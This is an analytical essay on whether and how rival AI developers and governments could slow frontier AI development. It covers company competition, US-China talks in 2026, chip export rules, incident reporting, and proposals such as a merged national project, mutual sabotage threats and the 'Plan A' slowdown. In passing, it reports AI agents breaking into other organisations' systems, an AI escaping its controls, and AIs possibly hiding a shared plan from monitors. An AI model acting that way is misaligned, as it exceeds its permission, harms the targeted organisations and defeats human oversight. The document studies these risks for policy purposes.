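Companies may blame their rivals for decisions they would have made anyway. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

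If competition is only an excuse for moving quickly, reducing the number of companies would do little to slow the rest. A monopolist might still hurry to earn money sooner, or because its managers thought the danger was small. If competition is the real reason, a common rule could make a large difference. Governments therefore need to know which is true, but companies have an incentive to blame competition either way.

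One sign of whether a company is trapped in a race it dislikes, or is using the race as an excuse, is whether it supports a rule that would remove the excuse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that trapped companies will welcome such a rule, and Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training fits that prediction. But a company risks little by supporting a strict law that seems unlikely to pass, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown. A much better test would be whether Anthropic accepted strict limits in an actual bill, even if it lost its lead as a result.

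OpenAI shelved a release and Anthropic delayed a training run while competitors carried on, so competition did not make restraint impossible for either company. These sacrifices are better evidence than proposals, but they may have been smaller than they looked. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November and that its shares rose on news of the delay. Investors may have admired the caution or expected a six-week delay to make little difference.

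Competition probably explains some of the companies' decisions and serves as an excuse for others. The companies have been willing to delay by weeks on their own, especially after embarrassing incidents, and they have copied one another's less burdensome precautions. None has shown that it would delay long enough to lose its competitive position. Anthropic explicitly declined to promise this in February 2026, and its promise to wait when it is clearly ahead applies only while it keeps that lead.

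## What governments have negotiated so far

Only a government can set binding rules for every AI developer in its territory. Governments have held more than a dozen summits and rounds of talks on AI since 2023. They have agreed on warnings, principles and ways to contact one another, but none of their published agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration set no limits and created no inspectors. Three more summits followed:

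| Summit | Did the US sign? | Did China sign? | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Warning of catastrophic risks, joint study |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Promise to work out when risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | Principles for open and inclusive AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary projects to spread the benefits of AI |

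The United States and China took opposite sides on the Seoul and Paris texts. Neither text would have slowed their companies down, so the burden of complying can't explain why they refused. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

Sixteen companies made a stronger promise in Seoul than the governments did. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The group included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, so even a large group of competitors could reach agreement. But the promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold.

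Another series of summits deals with military AI. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official US-Chinese dialogue on AI to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

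In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was an easy promise, since neither had said that it wanted to give AI that decision. Compliance would be very hard to check, because nobody outside a country's command system can see how much its officers rely on software.

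### Beijing and Washington in 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* links this to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it.

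Both governments want to keep such models from criminals and terrorists, and neither has to concede anything to the other to do so. This makes the goal much easier to discuss than limits on their own companies. TAG24 also reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing the chip dispute in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

US and Chinese officials planned to hold the first AI talks of the Trump administration in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

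The American and Chinese announcements of the talks, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about AI that far outperforms people.

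Presidents Trump and Xi reached no agreement on slowing AI development at their September meeting because neither wanted to negotiate one. Both had rejected calls for a slowdown from the American technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the most realistic goal for the next round was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

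### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent security risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted by the Brazilian magazine Veja in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The day before, Xi had urged the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

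Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump was more positive about safeguards when he described his conversation with Xi, saying they both thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

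Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks refers to human control of AI in general.

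Bessent's two sentences also differ in scope. Requiring human involvement in every decision would bar a drone from choosing and attacking a target by itself, while a rule covering only major actions could allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear promise, but the evidence that both sides agreed to it is weaker.

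The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists its main topics as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts. Putin said all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI.

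When the presidents met, the governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. They had also promised to hold a round of the AI dialogue in November, but neither government appears to have published an account of one by early December. Their armed forces did meet in November. They held two days of talks in Washington on crisis communications at the start of the month, and later three days of talks in Shanghai on avoiding dangerous encounters.

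Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit, which is on 14 and 15 December according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The American hosts have cut the G20's working groups to four, including one on innovation that covers AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, they want to discuss using AI and avoiding conflicting national rules more than safety restrictions. A broad agreement on limits therefore seems unlikely at the summit.

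### The chip rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced a rule on this remote access. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to stop remote computing from defeating the existing export restrictions. The bureau filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on the day Trump met Xi.

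Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

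At half their theoretical speed, 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a month, but one of 10²⁶ would take them about eight years. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power in one place to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

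Export controls could make an AI agreement harder to verify. The most practical form of inspection starts with each country declaring where its chips are, but a country that obtained chips by evading export controls would have to reveal how it got them. It might refuse to declare those chips even if it intended to keep to the agreement. An amnesty for chips acquired before the agreement could reduce this problem.

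Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. TechRadar quotes Bessent saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own industry, though he thinks that industry is probably many years behind. As China's chip industry advances, the United States and its allies become less able to restrict the supply of chips without Beijing's help.

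However, the new rule requires suppliers and data centres to find out more about who uses their chips. Inspectors verifying an agreement would need much the same information, so a system built for export control could later help them.

### Reporting incidents at home first

An incident channel is useful only if each government knows what has happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

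Without a legal duty to report, governments have to wait for companies to come forward. The break-ins by Google's models in May 2026 became public only in September. Unless Google had told officials privately, the American government could not have warned anyone for four months. Even a reporting law helps only once a company knows its models were involved. OpenAI wrote in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

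Reporting laws also make a government's silence stronger evidence that no serious incident has happened. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in any month, and a government passes on everything it learns. If it learns of only half of all incidents, there is about a 5 per cent chance that an incident has happened in a month without a message. If a law raises the share to 95 per cent, that chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

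Both countries have parts of such a system. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But the reports go to the state rather than the federal government, and a break-in that injured nobody might not count. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rule does not clearly cover an AI system that misbehaves during a test.

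The two governments could start with a narrow definition of an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government is more likely to report an accident than its own attack, because reporting the attack would mean admitting to it.

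Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protected sensitive information. A report on how an AI system escaped its controls could also reveal what the system can do. The same problem, on a larger scale, makes inspection difficult.

Emergency calls between governments also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. AI incidents could unfold much faster than that dispute, so the two governments would probably need technical staff who can talk without waiting for political approval.

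With more AI projects, more companies have to detect incidents and report them honestly, but a single law can cover all of them.

### What held the talks back

The talks produced no limit on AI development, and the clearest reason is that neither president was seeking one. The number of AI companies may have influenced that choice, but there is little direct evidence that it did. If the United States and China each had only one AI project, they would still disagree about chips, and Trump would presumably still oppose international regulation.

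Accidents at several companies may have helped the talks. The presidents agreed on the incident channel in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed break-ins by their models. They had agreed to start a dialogue in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused that decision. More projects create more opportunities for both a catastrophe and an accident that does limited damage and serves as a warning.

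The balance between the United States and China is a more convincing obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows.

A simple bargaining model shows why this balance could prevent a deal. Suppose the winner of the race gets a prize worth 100, and each country loses 10 to accidents and wasted effort if they race. If the United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 50 per cent, the United States expects 80 − 10 = 70 from racing and China expects 50 − 10 = 40. An agreement would have to give them at least 110 in total to satisfy both, but there is only 100 to divide.

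If each expected to lose 20 by racing instead, they would want 60 and 30, and an agreement could satisfy both. They would need to agree that racing was more dangerous than they had thought, but could still disagree about who was likely to win. This supports McGuire's view that dialogue is worthwhile even without cooperation on the technology, because it could help both governments understand the risks.

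Opposition to regulation in the United States explains the country's position on global AI agreements better than it explains its dealings with China. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, while the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris text weeks after taking office, even though the number of leading AI projects had hardly changed. But bilateral talks with China went further under Trump in 2026 than they had under Biden, so his opposition to global rules did not extend to every kind of cooperation.

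Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, a model that convinced many Americans that China was closer to the United States in AI than they had thought. Either the change of government or the increased rivalry could have made the United States less willing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit.

The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the Democrats would press for stricter controls on chips. The new Congress could therefore make it easier to bind American companies but harder to reach an agreement with Beijing.

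The presidents met on the day the new rule took effect, despite distrust over chips. But that distrust makes it harder for Chinese officials to believe that a joint limit would be fair, since the United States is already trying to limit China's computing power. The dispute also comes partly from competition for the lead, because the United States restricts chips to stay ahead.

American officials do not all agree on chips either. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this as evidence of a split between agencies. Different views within the administration have also slowed work on a memorandum about preventing military accidents, according to The Korea Times.

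### The European Union and the United Nations

The European Union has stronger legal powers over AI developers than any body that the United States and China have created together. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order companies to withdraw them from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

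The act already contains the kind of reporting duty that Triolo thinks the United States and China need, and it applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. In some cases the EU could learn of an incident at an American company before the American government does. But the EU's powers under the act mainly concern models on the European market. A company that kept a model in California for its own research could largely avoid them, and a fast takeoff would probably begin with a model used that way.

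The United Nations has a wider membership but much weaker powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence about non-military AI but cannot prescribe policy. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

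The panel could still give governments a shared estimate of where the danger begins, which Barrett and Dannenberg's students needed to cooperate. That depends on whether governments trust the panel, and the American vote suggests that the United States, whose participation is essential, may not.

### Countries with smaller AI projects

Middle powers have both helped and hindered efforts to control AI. Britain organised the Bletchley summit and tests American models through its AI Security Institute, but it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement.

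France provides the best evidence that a new AI project can weaken a government's support for regulation. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules. France and Germany delayed and complicated the agreement, but the final act still included binding rules for these models.

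A national AI project doesn't always turn a government against regulation. In South Korea, companies including Naver and Samsung build their own models, yet the country hosted the Seoul summit and has a law, in force since January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models. These duties may have been easier to accept because they apply only to models larger than most South Korean companies build.

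Other governments mainly want more access to AI. India will probably ask the G20 to make computing power and models available to developing countries, and seek a middle path between strict rules and none, according to NDTV Profit. Asia Times reports that China has responded to similar demands by forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing. Offering access to AI could help win support for an agreement, as offering access to civilian nuclear technology did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But countries that can get chips and models from competing powers have less reason to accept limits in return.

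Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that host large data centres could matter more than you would expect from their own AI projects, because inspectors would need their permission to check chips that foreign companies rent there. The new American rule also affects these countries, although they had no vote on it.

### Why the causes are hard to establish

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Each time, both countries had several AI projects, the United States was ahead, and the two governments distrusted each other over chips. Because these suspected obstacles to an agreement were present at every meeting, comparing the meetings can't show which one mattered most. The leaders could also have had private reasons beyond these.

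Comparing 2026 with the Biden years offers more variation, but too many things changed at once: the presidents, the companies, the technology and the chip controls. The lack of an agreement on pacing is also weak evidence about how hard one would be to reach, because the two presidents did not want one.

The governments have published their conclusions but not the proposals they rejected. If China had offered to declare all its chips, the United States might have refused because it expected to win the race, its companies feared exposing their secrets, or it did not trust the declaration. Only the second reason would clearly involve competition between private AI projects. A refusal for any of these reasons could have led to the same public promise to keep talking.

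## Proposals for one project, a joint project or many

Trump and Xi have not said publicly how many AI projects there should be. Among writers on AI policy, some want the US government to merge the American companies, some want countries to build AI together, and others want many companies to continue under shared rules. Nobody has tried any of these plans on frontier AI. Each depends on assumptions about the number of projects, the rivalry between them and the speed of progress, and could fail if one of those assumptions is badly wrong.

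### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over the leading AI work within a few years and turn it into a national project, with close allies as partners. He does not expect a treaty to prevent a race, because if two countries had similar AI capabilities, either could break out of the treaty to gain superintelligence. He writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

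Aschenbrenner therefore proposes building a lead and negotiating from it. In his view, a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would let the democracies pause for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would stop pursuing superintelligence and accept safety rules.

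This plan deals with breakout better than most proposals for cooperation, because a country that is years behind can't catch up quickly by cheating. But China would have to stay passive while the United States pulled ahead, and then trust a promise that nobody could enforce. *Freeing Thucydides*, quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, makes the general point that a rising state cannot guarantee how it will act later, so a declining one may prefer to fight while it still can. Suppose China values the American terms at 30 if the United States keeps its word and at zero if it doesn't, and sees a 40 per cent chance that it will. The offer is then worth 12 to China, which would prefer sabotage if it valued that at 15.

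The plan also depends on takeoff being neither too slow nor too fast. If takeoff is slow, the American lead may never become decisive, and China will have no reason to accept the terms. If it is very fast, there may be no time to negotiate after the lead becomes obvious and before superintelligence arrives.

### Would merging the American companies help?

A national project would replace five competing American projects with one. Even if China merged its companies too, two projects would still be racing. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with five.

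The research organisation Forethought considers the American half of this change in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Rivalry also has some benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

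Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Suppose the American companies are 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18 months away. If a merger cut the American time to nine months, the lead would grow from six months to nine, giving the United States more room to slow down later. But if China responded with a merger that cut its own time to 12 months, the lead would shrink to three. Forethought adds that a project founded to beat China might be politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

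Merging has mixed effects on security too. Spies would have fewer systems to attack, and the government could protect them better, but the merged project would be a more valuable target and attract more serious attacks. Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A single project would face no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and its leaders would work closely with the president, which would make a coup easier. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, though it thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

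Readers who discussed the essay online disagreed about several of these points. One compared each new project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AIs. If each of five projects had an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41 per cent. If they all used the same methods and shared the same flaws, it could be as low as 10 per cent, the same as for a single project. The urn argument is therefore strongest when projects differ in how careful they are.

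Another reader argued that the companies would be only as secure as the least secure one, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Others pointed out that power concentration matters only if people can control the AI. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, but someone who put it at 50 per cent might reasonably prefer a single project.

Some readers thought a merger would slow progress. They cited nuclear fusion, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s and progress slowed after funding went mostly to a few large machines. But fusion may have slowed for other reasons, such as the lack of good enough magnets. One reader also questioned who would run the project, since a president could appoint someone who did not take the danger seriously.

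For diplomacy, the main benefit of a merger is that the president could stop American frontier development with one order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project also develop ways to verify international limits, and that a separate division follow foreign progress and prepare for crises. The main drawback is that nationalising five companies would look to Beijing like preparation for a sprint, which in a trust dilemma gives China a reason to sprint as well. A law binding all five companies could provide most of the same control without sending that signal.

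### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence but argue that they count against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. On those assumptions, a country that saw its nuclear deterrent about to fail would have a reason to attack its rival's data centres. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals would keep up if they could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

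An AI system able to defeat every army could also overpower its owner. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would be decisive only if progress were very rapid, which would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if its developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower the rest of their own country. A democracy that raced to protect itself from foreign dictatorship could therefore become a dictatorship itself.

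They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits a trust dilemma only if the second player's payoff is read first.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

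The threshold is much higher in another of their examples, where the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States would go ahead in this case. It would refrain only if more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back.

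The thresholds differ because the examples make different assumptions about racing. In the first, a race is almost as bad as losing, so even weak evidence of restraint is enough. In the second, the United States expects to win and to control the result nine times out of ten. If it instead put the chance of disaster from its own project at 50 per cent, 50 per cent confidence in China would be enough. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments think their own success would be. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

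Here too, a government needs more confidence in each rival when there are more of them. If five rivals decide independently, it would need 64 per cent confidence in each at the 11 per cent threshold, and 98 per cent at the 90 per cent threshold.

Calling the situation a trust dilemma also assumes that a government gains nothing worthwhile by racing alone. This is true if it cares only about survival and expects the agreement to last. A government that also wants to spread its values, or expects every agreement to fail eventually, may still prefer to win the race. The argument is therefore a good one against racing purely from fear, but not against racing to dominate.

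Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify than a ban on AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would be separate from the rest of the economy. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. But private competition already makes such a project harder to distinguish, because the leading companies use the same staff and data centres for commercial models as they would for superintelligence. An inspector might be unable to tell where ordinary product development ended.

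### A project that countries own together

Rivals could build superintelligence together instead of agreeing not to build it. One possible model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income. CERN publishes its results and does no military work.

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave more votes to members with larger investments. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held about 61 per cent of it. The United States, which had started and led the project, gave up formal control under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 and limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes.

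The Soviet Union stayed out of both CERN and Intelsat and set up its own versions with its allies, a physics institute at Dubna in 1956 and the satellite organisation Intersputnik in 1971. This did little harm because a second set of accelerators or satellites threatened nobody, but a second superintelligence project would restore the race that the joint project was meant to end.

A joint AI project would therefore have to be exclusive to prevent a race. The United States and China would have to close or absorb the frontier work of about nine companies, including some of the most valuable in the world, and stop building their own military versions. They would also have to share control. If each member had one vote, smaller countries could outvote both superpowers, while allocating votes by computing power would probably leave the United States in charge.

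Each member would also learn how the AI worked, so a member that left could resume development almost level with the others. Keeping the chips in several countries, with no member holding enough to continue alone, would reduce this danger. The American planners of 1946 faced a similar problem with jointly owned nuclear plants, which a host country could seize.

*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes a less demanding joint project, for countries other than the United States and China. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries, and suggests that governments call some of them home and pool data and computing power. It accepts that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more money. The countries wouldn't need permission from the United States or China, but a successful project would add a competitor to the race.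 That might give them more influence over an agreement, or make them as protective of their project as France was of Mistral.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, along with national regulation, international inspectors and a non-proliferation treaty. If that partnership did all the frontier work, China would have to accept a position like that of the states without nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has several strong AI projects of its own, so it is in a much better position to refuse than most of those states were.

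### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rivals to restrain one another without a treaty. If one country races to build superintelligence, others can disrupt the effort, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Each government knows this and so has less reason to try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

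The greatest advantage of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it needs nobody's consent. But governments must notice a rival's rush to superintelligence in time and be able to stop it. A fast takeoff makes both harder, especially if progress comes from better algorithms on chips a company already uses to serve customers. An attack on a data centre would also be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state.

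With two powers, a country whose data centre is sabotaged can usually guess who did it. With five, it may punish the wrong one, and each possible saboteur may wait for another to take the risk. False alarms also become more likely because each power watches all the others, which makes two pairs of watcher and target with two powers and 20 with five. If each watcher had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly attacking a given target, the chance of at least one mistaken attack a year would rise from 2 per cent with two powers to 18 per cent with five.

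More projects inside one country also weaken deterrence because it is harder to stop them all. If Chinese sabotage had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each project, independently, it would stop a merged American project 80 per cent of the time but all five private companies only 33 per cent of the time. Having several projects therefore makes each country safer from attack but makes its restraint less certain.

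### Many projects under one set of rules

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan that would keep many projects and slow them all down. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a deal in which the United States proposes joint regulation around 2029, after a series of alarming AI models, and China accepts. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones (the group behind the plan expects them to find 98.5 per cent), and move the chips to data centres that both can inspect.

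Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train models in those data centres. The models may not exceed a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise together. Around 2035 the ceiling stops rising, at roughly the level of the best human experts. For the next five years, large numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

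The group also thinks going too slowly is dangerous. The agreement might collapse, as arms treaties have, or a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might eventually succeed. Better technology would also let smaller and smaller groups build dangerous AI. The group therefore rejects an open-ended halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, although it includes a similar proposal, Plan S, as an alternative.

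Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the principles of its plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but could keep customers' conversations private. Competitors in many countries could then catch up with the leaders. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's aim as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

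The proposal for many projects is partly meant to prevent anyone from monopolising AI. A few companies with far better AI than everyone else could take over much of the economy, influence elections and eventually command armies of robots. If dozens of companies had similar systems, customers and governments could turn to another supplier. AIs from one company could also monitor those from another, making it harder for AIs to hide a shared plan.

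Open research also gives AI companies less reason to hurry. According to the plan, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, their main advantage over competitors is better algorithms, which they would lose if everyone had to publish. Gan's racing model agrees: when labs immediately share every finding, they slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that researchers at rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose unsafe work.

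Many companies wouldn't mean many negotiators, because each country would regulate its own. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than two governments that sign a treaty and then stop working together. Other countries would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth for joining, but would have little or no vote.

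Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later could be much faster than the one the agreement stopped. Kokotajlo estimates that the competitors might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute. The plan would therefore make chips built after the deal easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM.

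### Objections to Plan A

According to thezvi, the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so the plan would impose heavy burdens to prevent an imaginary danger. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to support any of the proposals in this section, including a national race. Objections from people who do expect superintelligence mostly concern how the two governments would run the deal.

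*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators think it is dangerous but Chinese regulators disagree, so the presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi gives in. Governments might reasonably want a better way to settle disputes before letting a rival destroy their data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that even this kind of bargaining would be an improvement on the present, and invited critics to propose a better system.

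The same essay argues that the threat to destroy compute is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a rival had begun a takeoff. A country that relied less on AI might also start the destruction for an unrelated reason, because it would lose less than its rival. The number of companies matters little here, but a third country with its own switch could also start the destruction.

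China's consent is also uncertain. The plan assumes that China will be well behind in 2029 and will welcome a guaranteed tie. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that China will feel desperate enough to accept such intrusive inspections. The author replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to agree. That is true, but a deal needs both governments to want it at the same time, and each could then wait for the other to become more worried.

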